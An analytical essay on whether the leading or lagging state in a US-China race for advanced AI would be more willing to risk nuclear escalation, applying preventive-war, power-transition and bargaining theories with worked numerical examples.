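# Which side of an AI race would be more willing to risk nuclear escalation

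## The AI race and the ways it could raise nuclear risk

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. Some international relations scholars worry that this competition could push them towards war, because the winner might become far stronger than the other. The state that is behind in the race (the laggard) might use force to stop its rival's breakthrough, or the state that is ahead (the leader) might use force to keep a lead it expects to lose. Either choice would risk nuclear escalation. One state could be more willing than the other to accept that risk even if the risk is low for both.

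Most observers think the United States is ahead in AI. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the last year have consistently shown an American lead, although commentators keep describing China as catching up.

Scholars tend to avoid calling the whole competition an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). They often speak instead of a technology race, which may contain an arms race in military AI. The United States and China may also want different things from the race. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire the most advanced AI. China does not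 yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the strategist Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use.

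### Why AGI might shift power abruptly

The fear of war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) more than AI in general. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Mueller reserves the term for systems that can also improve themselves autonomously. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, uses it for anything from present-day language models to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability. Nobody knows where the threshold for AGI lies, and Mitre and Predd say in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that it may be unknowable.

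The balance of power between states has always shifted, usually over decades, as their economies and populations grew at different rates. AGI might compress such a shift into a few years or less. This would happen through a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the work of designing AI, the improved systems do that work better, and each new generation takes less time to develop. Researchers call the extreme case an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of it. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

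A state that entered an intelligence explosion first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all other states. According to Mueller, enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

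AI's military effects may arrive more slowly. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. Fearon similarly argues that an AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle the production process and integrate the weapon into a military organisation, with disagreements at every stage. However, the risk of war depends more on what decision-makers believe than on what the technology can do. A president who wrongly thinks that a rival is months from dominance has the same reason to act as one who is right. Leaders could also underestimate the technology. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it.

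### Preventive and preemptive action

Preventive action is force or sabotage that a state uses now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Preemptive action is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent. For example, a teenager acts preventively by picking a fight with a younger neighbour who will be stronger by next summer, and preemptively by hitting first when the neighbour's fist is already coming.

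A state that attacks preventively could have waited, but chose not to because waiting looked worse. That choice matters legally. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be lawful, while a merely preventive one usually is not. He also excludes normal peaceful competition, so subsidies or the recruitment of a rival's engineers would not count as preventive attacks.

An attack on a rival's AI programme would normally be preventive, since a data centre training a model poses no imminent threat of attack. The targets could include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models and the people who build them.

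### What nuclear weapons change

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear attack. States secure it by spreading their weapons across submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, so that no enemy can be confident of destroying them all at once. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a state that grew enormously rich through AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

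Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-based intelligence work might reveal where a rival keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines, making it more feasible to strike them with little fear of retaliation. Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on such a strike, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed and there is no realistic way to test them together beforehand. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide nuclear weapons at sea or inside the attacker's own country.

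Fearon's argument is persuasive for a state that has invested in its nuclear forces and has time to adapt them, but it is less persuasive in a crisis. A state that merely suspects its weapons have become vulnerable may keep them ready to launch at short notice and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. A preventive strike by one side could then set off a preemptive strike by the other.

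### Steps from sabotage to nuclear use

A race could become nuclear by degrees. In rough order of severity, the steps are these:

1. Covert sabotage. An intelligence service damages power equipment, tampers with chips before delivery or bribes an engineer to spoil a training run. The victim may be unable to tell an attack from an accident.
2. Cyberattack. Hackers disable a data centre or corrupt the model inside it. The victim will probably suspect its rival, but may lack proof.
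3. Conventional strike on AI facilities. Missiles hit data centres, chip factories or the power stations that supply them. There is little doubt about who fired, and the missiles have landed in a nuclear-armed state.
4. Retaliation. The victim hits back, and perhaps harder. Mueller argues that a threat to damage the attacker's AI sector in return would probably not be enough to deter, so that the victim would need to threaten something worse. If deterrence failed, it would then face pressure to carry out the threat.
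5. Nuclear threat. One side, possibly the one losing the conventional exchange, puts its nuclear forces on alert or warns that it will use them.
6. Nuclear use. It might begin with a single weapon, fired as a warning or against a military target, and grow into a general exchange.

States can stop at any step or skip some. Governments have used or considered nearly all of the non-nuclear methods against rivals' nuclear weapons programmes, so the early steps are not exotic. The threat of using such sabotage against rivals' AI projects is also the basis of a proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

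The lower steps are tempting because they take few resources. Mueller points out that a state has little reason to hold back from such an attack even if the chance of success is tiny. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined rival's AI programme. If sabotage failed to stop its rival, a government would have to choose between giving up and using more violent means. That choice is probably the most dangerous point in the sequence, because a missile strike is much harder to deny than failed malware.

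The race could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China disputes its status. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war. Once fighting began, either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it. Faster and more automated weapons would also leave decision-makers less time to work out what was happening.

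### Motive, means and accepted risk

A state can risk nuclear war without intending it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government was willing to accept some danger of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues use this case to make the same distinction for AI. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

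To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a missile strike on a data centre has a one in two chance of provoking retaliation, that retaliation has a one in four chance of leading to nuclear threats, and that such threats have a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear use. The probability that the strike leads to nuclear use by this path is then 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 80. Decision-makers who order the strike accept that risk, even if they choose only the strike itself and never calculate the probability of what could follow.

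Fearon describes the resulting contest as an auction. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between major powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between two states with second-strike capability, the side losing on the battlefield can always raise the danger of nuclear war, and the other must match the bid or back down. The outcome depends on how much each side cares about what is at stake as well as on strength.

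Discussions of which side of an AI race would be more dangerous often fail to separate motive, means and accepted risk. Motive is how much a state stands to lose by holding back, compared with what it could expect from acting. Means are the agents, hackers and missiles it could use, and a target fragile enough for them to break. Accepted risk is the highest probability of nuclear war at which the state would still act.

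A state's fear of a rival's breakthrough, its ability to stop it, and the nuclear risk it will accept can vary independently. A state may dread the breakthrough but not attack because it has no way of stopping it. Another may have excellent hackers and use them often because it expects cyberattacks to stay far below the nuclear threshold, so frequent sabotage would be poor evidence that it is willing to risk nuclear escalation. North Korea could not defeat the United States in a conventional war, but Fearon thinks it plausible that Kim Jong Un would accept the very high risk of launching missiles if he believed he was losing power.

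Mueller stresses that a state with a motive to attack will do so only if deterrence also fails, meaning that its decision-makers conclude the likely consequences are worth it. Motive and means affect a state's willingness to risk nuclear escalation only to the extent that they change how much risk it would accept or how much it would need to take.

### The approach, the monopoly and the catch-up

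Each side's position changes over three phases of the race. In the approach phase, neither state has AGI, but at least one seems close to it. In the monopoly phase, only one state has AGI. In the catch-up phase, its rival is about to get AGI too, and the first state's advantage is running out.

The purpose of a preventive attack depends on the phase of the race. While both states are approaching AGI, one would attack to keep the other from gaining a monopoly. Once one state has AGI and the other is catching up, the leader would attack to preserve its monopoly. It is least clear what either state would do during the monopoly itself. The state without AGI has to decide whether to act while its nuclear deterrent still works or wait and try to copy what its rival has built, and the state with AGI has to decide how to use an advantage that may not last. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability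 of war to be low in absolute terms, but they consider a preventive war more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one.

A real race might not pass through all three phases. The two states could reach AGI at almost the same time, or spies could steal the breakthrough so quickly that the monopoly was brief. The first state might also become so powerful that its rival never got the chance to catch up.

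A declining state is one that expects its relative power to fall, whatever its present rank, so a state that is behind is not necessarily declining. Judged by AI alone, the laggard is the declining state when the gap is growing, and the leader is the declining state when the gap is shrinking.

Recent reports differ on whether China or the United States is the declining side. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, tighter chip controls and new barriers to copying American models could extend China's lag to as much as nine months, which would leave China behind and declining. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, which would mean the United States is ahead but declining. In theories of preventive war, expected decline gives a state a motive to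 fight, so that motive could strengthen or fade from one phase of the race to the next even if the state's position stays the same.

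## Why states that expect to decline may fight

A state that expects to become weaker than its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning. The political scientist Jack Levy calls this the preventive motivation in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). Declining states do not always act on it. In a later essay, *Preventive War*, Levy notes that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Theories of preventive war therefore have to explain when a state fears decline enough to risk war.

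### The fears behind the preventive motivation

Decision-makers have a preventive motivation to fight when they believe that their state's military power, or its potential to build such power, is declining relative to an adversary's, and they fear the consequences. In Levy's account, a power shift creates this motivation, which may then help cause a war along with other factors.

Decline is relative, so a state can decline while it grows. If computing power were all that mattered, a state that doubled its supply every year would still be declining if its rival tripled its own. The trend that matters is the one decision-makers perceive, even if they are wrong.

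A state that expects to decline may fear that it will lose leverage and that its rival will keep raising its demands. A government that expected its rival to have AGI within two years might fear demands over territory, trade or its own weapons that it could refuse today but not then. It may also fear that war will come anyway, when it is less likely to win. The two states could try to agree on limits before the power shift, but the rising state cannot easily bind itself not to use its later strength. In formal models of bargaining, this is called a commitment problem.

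Levy considers power the main issue and the particular dispute between the two states secondary. A state could therefore provoke an attack by growing stronger, even if it makes no new demands.

A state with a preventive motivation wants war soon, though it might try to provoke its rival into firing first so that the rival gets the blame. A state acting preemptively would usually rather avoid war. But Levy notes that the less time a state has to correct its decline, the more its situation resembles preemption and the stronger its incentive to attack. If AGI shifted power in months, a preventive attack might seem almost as urgent as a preemptive one.

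### What makes the motivation stronger or weaker

Levy (1987) proposes that a state's motivation to fight before it declines depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a future war is, and how likely it thinks it is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

A fast decline leaves less time to build weapons, find allies or reach an accommodation with the rival. Leaders may also take the speed of the decline as a sign of how far it will go. Nobody knows how much power AGI would confer, so a government that saw its rival's models improving very quickly might assume the worst about how far they would improve.

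Levy expects complete reversals of rank to be more dangerous than limited shifts, because a larger shift would force the declining state to concede more later. But a limited shift can also be dangerous if it takes the rival across an important military threshold. His clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons, though he also mentions other technological breakthroughs. AGI might be such a threshold. If so, a modest lead in AI that had caused little concern for years could become alarming as the rival neared AGI. Levy adds that scholars have not established which kinds of power shift frighten states most, so comparing AGI to nuclear weapons is a guess.

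Whether a decline is permanent also matters, because a state that expects to recover has a reason to wait. A laggard that thought it could copy its rival's AGI within a year would have less to fear than one that expected the rival's lead to last.

The probability of a future war depends on what the rival is likely to do with its strength. Long rivalries and unresolved territorial disputes make war seem more likely, and the United States and China have both, with Taiwan as the obvious dispute. Decision-makers who think war is inevitable have little to lose by choosing when it starts. In 1987 Levy suggested that those who think war is less certain may favour a limited preventive attack, because it carries fewer risks.

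Weak states rarely attack strong ones, even when they are falling further behind, because they are unlikely to win. But according to Levy, a better chance of victory does not always strengthen the motivation for preventive war. A state with an enormous advantage over a small but growing opponent faces no immediate threat, so it can wait. The preventive motivation should therefore be strongest in a state that could win now but has begun to doubt that it could win later.

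In an AI race, decision-makers might expect a fast, large and permanent decline, and they might also expect a war. But neither side could count on winning a war at an acceptable cost against a rival with nuclear second-strike capability. On Levy's variables, a declining state would strongly fear the future but have very little chance of changing it by force.

A limited strike might look more promising than a war. Levy says its appeal depends on whether it would reduce the rival's capabilities, how the rival would respond, and how soon the rival could rebuild. If the rival could replace a destroyed data centre in a year, the attacker would have risked retaliation for only a year's delay. That delay could still be valuable if the attacker expected to reach AGI in that time.

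States can also respond to decline without fighting, by arming, looking for allies or reviving their economies. Levy suspects that great powers are reluctant to rely on allies for long-term security, because alliances tend to be short-lived, and he notes that economic revival takes time. In an AI race, a declining state could also build more data centres and hire more researchers. These peaceful alternatives would help most if power shifted slowly, which is also when the motivation for preventive war is weakest.

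### The people who decide

Two governments facing the same decline could respond differently because their decision-makers have different attitudes to risk. Levy draws on psychology experiments in which people usually take a sure gain over a gamble worth 20 to 30 per cent more on average. When they face a sure loss, they usually gamble, even if the gamble's average loss is larger. Someone might take a certain $100 over a gamble that pays $125 on average, but accept a gamble that loses $125 on average to avoid a certain loss of $100.

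If decision-makers behave like the people in these experiments, those who see decline as certain will accept a riskier war than a risk-neutral calculation would justify, and those who expect their state to rise will avoid risking that gain. But the experiments tested individuals choosing between known sums, whereas a government deciding whether to risk nuclear war decides as a group and does not know the odds. The experiments give a reason to expect declining states to be bolder, but do not show how much bolder.

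Domestic politics can strengthen or weaken a state's motivation for preventive war. Levy's article lists the political influence of the armed forces and leaders' insecurity at home among the factors. Economic trouble can weaken both a state's military power and its government's popularity, making war seem like a way out of both problems. Levy also thinks it reasonable to suppose that the motivation is weaker in democracies. In his later essay, he writes that scholars still have to test this claim, and he rejects the stronger claim that democracies never fight preventive wars. This evidence is too weak to assume that American democracy makes the United States the more cautious side.

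Politicians also have a selfish reason to wait. A war fought now would hurt them politically, while the harm from delay may fall on their successors. Levy cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it unlike politicians to gamble without limit for a speculative long-term gain. This restraint would be weaker in a fast AI race, because a president can leave a thirty-year power shift to a successor, but probably not one that will be complete before the next election.

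### Prevention as a motive

Levy's later essay defines preventive war narrowly, as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Other scholars define it more broadly. Jonathan Renshon would include action against any grave threat to national security, such as a loss of prestige, and the historian Paul Schroeder would add wars fought to restore a collapsing international order. If a state bombed its rival's laboratories only to avoid the humiliation of finishing second, its action might be preventive by Renshon's definition but would not be by Levy's.

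Levy also distinguishes preventive war from other ways of forestalling decline, including covert action. In his terms, secretly sabotaging a data centre would be an alternative to preventive war, though it would serve the same purpose. His theory can help explain why a state would want to sabotage its rival, but his hypotheses about the costs of war apply only partly to a state that hopes to escape detection.

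Even with the narrow definition, Levy prefers to treat prevention as a motive or a strategy instead of a type of war. Most wars have several causes, and the phrase "preventive war" puts one of them in the name of the thing being explained. It is also unclear how important the preventive motive must be for a war to count as preventive. Levy cannot think of any war for which that motive was sufficient on its own.

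The distinction is useful for AI because a war could start over Taiwan while fear of a rival's AI breakthrough made one side less willing to compromise. Analysts would do better to ask whether that government would have taken the same risk if it had not expected to decline, rather than argue over whether this was an "AI war".

### From expected decline to a dangerous policy

Levy describes most research in this area as a collection of separate hypotheses and credits Dale Copeland with a more integrated theory. Copeland calls it dynamic differentials theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2013, first published in 2000). A differential is the gap in relative military power between great powers, and it is dynamic because decision-makers also consider how the gap is likely to change. The theory is about major wars, meaning massive wars that threaten the whole system of states.

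The theory assumes that states are rational, want security, and cannot be sure of each other's future intentions. Copeland argues that under those conditions, a militarily dominant but declining state is the most likely to start a major war. It attacks because it cannot trust a rival to leave it alone once that rival is stronger, and it need not be greedy or aggressive to do so.

Wikisum's *Copeland*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, lists six quantities that the declining state has to estimate. The first three describe its position:

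1. Its present military power compared with its rival's.
2. The depth of its future decline if it takes no strong action.
3. The probability that this decline will happen.

The other three concern the consequences of acting or waiting:

4. How far a hard-line policy would stop the decline.
5. How much such a policy would raise the chance of an inadvertent major war, one that neither side set out to fight.
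6. How likely the rival is to attack later if it keeps rising.

The state then picks the response that gives it the best overall chance of survival over the foreseeable future. In the notes, the options are, from mildest to most aggressive, reassuring or accommodating the rival, doing nothing, trying to deter or contain it, starting a crisis, and starting a war.

Suppose the leading state in AI expects a rival to overtake it. It could offer to share the technology, ignore the problem, or threaten to retaliate if the rival ever attacked. It could also start a crisis by demanding that the rival shut down a training run and moving warships into position, or it could bomb the data centre. If the expected decline is shallow or unlikely, the milder responses are safer. As the decline becomes deeper and more certain, the leader should be willing to run a greater risk of inadvertent war. But if the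 rival had copies of its models elsewhere and could carry on after a strike, the strike would not stop the decline, and the leader would gain nothing by running that risk.

Copeland's theory fits nuclear escalation better than a theory of deliberate war would, because it only requires a government to prefer a crisis that might get out of control to a future at its rival's mercy. According to Wikisum, Copeland also describes several ways a crisis can become a war. A state may use the crisis as a pretext for an attack it already wanted. It may hope for concessions, then find that it would rather fight than accept the status quo. Or it may prefer the status quo to war, but fight because backing down would make it look weak.

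Copeland also divides power into three kinds. Military power is what a state can fight with now, economic power is what it can produce, and potential power is the resources it could later turn into economic strength. A state that is ahead in military power but behind in the other two has particular reason to worry, because its rival can keep growing long after the state itself has reached its limit. Its decline then looks both deep and inevitable, and Copeland thinks both qualities make major war more likely.

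The theory covers leaders in less detail. It implies that two governments with identical estimates should choose the same policy, whatever their domestic politics or willingness to take risks. Levy's variables are a useful supplement because nobody could estimate several of Copeland's quantities in an AI race, so decision-makers would have to rely on their own judgement.

### Why a two-power system is different

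When there are several great powers, Copeland thinks a major war is likely only if a declining state has significant military superiority. When there are just two, a declining state can attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker.

A declining state has less reason to start a preventive war in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one, partly because of what third states might do. Levy, drawing on Copeland, explains that such a war may weaken the attacker as well as its target. Another great power could then take advantage in a multipolar system, but in a bipolar system the remaining states are too far behind to pose the same danger. A declining state in a multipolar system also has a better chance of finding allies to protect it later, so it has less need to attack now.

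In Copeland's account of bipolarity, a second-ranked state that expected to fall much further behind could also start a major war, having decided that its position was as good as it would ever be. A laggard in the AI race could therefore be dangerous even if it were not ahead in other kinds of power.

However, the AI race may not be purely bipolar. The United States and China are the main competitors, but Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal and would remain a threat to whichever of them survived a war. The United States and China also depend on other states for parts of the chip supply chain. A government that took these other states into account would have more reason to hold back than Copeland's two-power case suggests.

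### Whether the rising state attacks first

In power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski developed and later tested with Jacek Kugler, the rising state starts the war rather than the declining one. As Copeland describes the theory, a single dominant state keeps the peace because it benefits from the existing political and military order. The danger of war comes when a second state rises to near equality. This challenger is dissatisfied with its share of status and rewards, so it goes to war to get more.

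Copeland objects that a rising state has no logical reason to attack while it is still rising, because waiting will make it easier to get what it wants, whether that is security or prestige. He adds that declining great powers began the fighting in the major wars he examined, and that Germany, the standard example of a rising challenger, started both world wars only after it saw its decline coming. Levy similarly infers from the psychological experiments that a state expecting an almost certain gain should avoid risking it in a war. He accepts that a rapid rise could embolden a challenger, but thinks this matters less than the fear felt by the state being overtaken.

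The objection is strong, but it holds only if the rising state can wait safely. A rising state may strike first because it suspects that the dominant state is about to attack. It may also fight because it believes that its rise is about to end. In that case, it has been rising but expects to decline, so proponents of either theory could cite the resulting war as evidence.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) can be read as supporting either side. Copeland groups Gilpin with Organski because both associate major war with a challenger that has nearly caught up. But Levy draws on Gilpin's work for the idea that a hegemon, or leading state, has an especially strong incentive for prevention. The hegemon has the most influence over how benefits are distributed in the international system, so it would lose that influence as well as its military rank if another state overtook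 it. In Gilpin's account, the declining hegemon could therefore be dangerous as well as the challenger.

To tell the theories apart, historians would have to establish whether the attacker expected its relative power to rise or fall if it waited. Private records showing that decision-makers feared losing power over the next few years would support Levy and Copeland. Records showing that they expected to keep growing stronger, but attacked because they resented their place in the existing order, would support Organski and Kugler. Public justifications would be poor evidence, because a government that wants to expand also has reason to claim self-defence.

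The timing of wars should also help, but its interpretation depends on how researchers measure power. Organski and Kugler found that the world wars broke out after the challenger had passed the dominant state on its own, but before its coalition had passed the dominant state's coalition. Copeland takes the first half of this finding as a sign that Germany, the challenger, was already superior, while later versions of power transition theory emphasise the rough equality of the alliances. The same wars look like a dominant state attacking or a challenger reaching equality, depending on whether researchers count allies. Standard statistical measures of power have another weakness that bears directly on AI. Levy points out that they capture gradual changes in armies, economies and populations but miss sudden jumps in military strength, including those from new technology.

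Lists of wars also leave out declines that ended peacefully, so even if declining states started every major war, decline might only rarely lead to war. Copeland's historical record is better evidence about which state starts a war than about how likely war is.

### Four positions in an AI race

Applied to AI, these theories point to different states as dangerous. The table assumes, for the moment, that AI determines a state's overall power.

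| Position in the race | Levy | Copeland | Organski and Kugler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gaining | Little preventive motive, because its power is rising | Low danger, because it does better by waiting | Low danger, because no challenger is close |
| Leader losing its lead | Strong motive, and better odds now than later | Highest danger, as a dominant state in decline | A dangerous period, but the laggard is the likely attacker |
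| Laggard catching up | Little preventive motive, because time is on its side | Low danger, unless it expects its rise to end | Highest danger, as a challenger nearing equality |
| Laggard falling further behind | Strong motive, but usually poor odds of winning | Dangerous in a two-power system if the decline looks deep and inevitable | Low danger, because it is moving away from equality |

When the gap between the two sides is growing, Levy's and Copeland's theories imply that the laggard would be more willing to risk nuclear escalation, although its weakness may deter it. Organski and Kugler's theory implies little danger from either side.

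When the gap is shrinking, Levy's and Copeland's theories predict that the leader will be more willing to fight, while Organski and Kugler's predicts that the laggard will be. Copeland's argument about waiting makes the leader the better guess, as long as the laggard expects to keep catching up. New chip controls or a failed training run could suddenly change that expectation and give the laggard a preventive motive too.

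These theories all imply little danger from a leader that is pulling away. Classical realists, such as Hans Morgenthau, would disagree. In Copeland's summary, they believe a state with a large advantage is the most likely to attack, because it expects to benefit from war. On this view, a leader that is extending its advantage might use its AI to expand, though out of ambition and confidence rather than fear of decline.

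### Why "the declining state" does not name a side

In theories of preventive war, a declining state has a reason to fight, but the theories give no way to tell in advance whether that state is the United States or China. The laggard can have this motive while the gap in AI is growing, and the leader can have it once the gap starts to shrink.

AI is also only one source of power. A state could lead in AI while its rival had more factories, more warships on the way and a faster-growing economy. By Copeland's reasoning, that leader might feel it was declining even as its lead in AI grew. It might then see AGI as a way to reverse the decline, and be especially unwilling to let its rival build it first. Levy similarly argues that, in power transition theory, which state counts as the leader and which as the challenger depends on the region and the kind of power the analyst considers.

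Two rival states may each expect to decline relative to the other. Levy says that both can have a motive for preventive war if at least one misjudges the trend, or if they measure power differently. A global power may worry about losing its worldwide dominance to a rising regional power, while the regional power worries about losing its region to the global power. In an AI race, American decision-makers might focus on China's industrial output while Chinese decision-makers focused on America's best models, and each government could conclude that its own position would weaken over time.

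Two governments that agreed on every fact could still both fear decline. Suppose both thought they had equal chances of reaching AGI first, and that whoever came second would fall permanently behind. Neither would be declining yet, but each would face what it saw as a 50% chance of steep decline. Copeland's theory allows for this because it treats the probability of decline separately from its depth. Both states could then have a preventive motive, and the side more willing to risk nuclear escalation would be the one that expected to lose more by coming second, or that had a better way of stopping its rival.

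## How much nuclear risk a state would accept

A state that fears decline still has to decide how much danger it will accept to prevent it. Political scientists have modeled mathematically when a rational state would fight rather than wait, but mostly for conventional wars. Either side would probably lose more in a deliberate nuclear war than it could gain, so nuclear-armed rivals have to decide how much risk of such a war they would take to stop a breakthrough or protect a lead.

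### Why rivals may fail to reach a deal

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, both would gain by giving it roughly 80 per cent of what is in dispute and avoiding the fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from this reasoning but argues that a race for superintelligence could still lead to war, especially because of the commitment problem, which is that states can't guarantee they will keep to a settlement later.

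Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models this problem with two states, one rising and one declining. In each of an endless series of periods, the rising state demands a share of something valuable, such as territory, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all of it from then on.

Both states know each other's strength and aims, so neither can miscalculate, but nobody can enforce a promise. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, whatever it said earlier. The declining state expects its rival to offer worse terms rather than attack, and it expects to accept those terms because by then fighting would be even worse.

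The declining state also cannot credibly commit to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, because fighting would leave it worse off than giving in. If it could make that commitment, its bargaining position would not weaken.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not solve the problem by giving up some of its future strength. States sometimes do this, for example by accepting demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. In an AI race, the equivalent would be a limit on computing power or on training new models. Such a limit would help only if the other side could check it and the rising state could not easily reverse it.

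### When the declining state would rather fight

Suppose that the prize is worth 1 in each period. The declining state's decision then depends on four quantities:

- p1 is its chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning a war from the next period onwards.
- d is the discount factor, which measures how much it values the future. If d is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today.
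- c is the cost of war to it per period.

If the state fights now, it can expect p1 − c per period, which is worth (p1 − c)/(1 − d) in total. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. From then on its rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is p2 − c per period. The state therefore prefers war if:

(p1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 − c)/(1 − d)

This simplifies to:

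**p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + c)**

Fearon writes the same condition using the rising state's chances of winning and a one-off cost of war. This version applies only if p2 is at least c. Otherwise the declining state would rather accept nothing than fight later, so its rival would not need to offer it anything.

For example, suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.2, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1. The left side of the inequality is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.32, and the right side is 0.1 × 1.1, or 0.11. The declining state will fight, because war is worth 4 to it in total, while peace is worth only 1.9 even if its rival gives it the whole prize in the first period.

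If the rising state faced the same cost of war as the declining state, each could expect 0.4 per period from fighting now, so both would prefer splitting the prize evenly forever to fighting. But after the power shift, the rising state could cut the declining state's share to 0.1 without provoking a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the rising state to keep to an even split.

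### Why the size and speed of the shift matter

A small power shift would not cause a war in this example. The declining state would accept peace if its chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.44, but would fight if that chance fell to 0.43.

The speed of the decline matters because the rising state can compensate its rival only with what there is to divide in that period. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 took place in five equal steps, one per period, the declining state would not fight at any of them, because its rival could compensate it for each small loss as it came. The same fall in a single period would be too large to compensate for.

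*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalises this result. War follows when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting.

Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive war. A state that decides to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival if striking first brings a large advantage. The mechanism can also apply when states bargain over a source of power, such as a strategic mountain range, because each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. Advanced chips could be a similar source of power in an AI race.

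Concessions of this kind need not end in war. Powell describes an earlier model by Fearon in which the rising state gains ground gradually and the other side never finds it worthwhile to fight, as long as small concessions have small effects on power. A concession that causes a jump in power can make fighting worthwhile, though Powell thinks the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. A chip sale that slightly speeds up a rival's research would have only a small effect on power, but one that enables the rival to reach AGI might cause a jump.

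Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large, rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare, which limits how many past wars the theory can explain. An intelligence explosion would be an exception. If AI instead changed military power over decades, as earlier technologies often did, the commitment problem would be much milder.

### Why a nuclear war would not pay

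Now suppose the losses from war in the example rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per period and everything else stays the same. The declining state still has an even chance of winning, but fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1 per period, so it would be better off giving up the whole prize than fighting.

The inequality no longer applies because p2 is smaller than c, even though it still appears to predict war (0.32 is greater than 0.1 × 1.6, or 0.16). The declining state would not fight later on any terms, and it would not fight now either. With these numbers, war stops being worthwhile once c reaches 0.4.

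Powell's version leads to a similar conclusion. Let f be the fraction of the prize that war destroys, and let D be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If the states care enough about the future, they fight when:

D(1 − f) > f

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, D, the fall in a state's chance of winning, has to be more than 0.25. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because the chance cannot drop by more than 1. A full nuclear exchange would probably destroy far more than half of what either government values.

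A rational state would therefore not start a nuclear war on purpose to avoid decline, however fast or permanent the decline was. The exception is a state that believed it could destroy its rival's nuclear forces and escape retaliation, because it would expect to suffer much less damage. A rational state might still take less drastic steps that could lead to nuclear war.

### Threats that leave something to chance

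In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) points out that most threats are somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them. A threat of deliberate nuclear war is an extreme case. If a laggard threatened to destroy both countries unless its rival stopped training a model, the rival would have good reason to doubt it.

The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this difficulty in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980). A state making such a threat creates a situation that might get out of control, without saying that it will choose disaster, and makes clear that the danger will last until its rival gives way. Using shared danger in this way is called brinkmanship.

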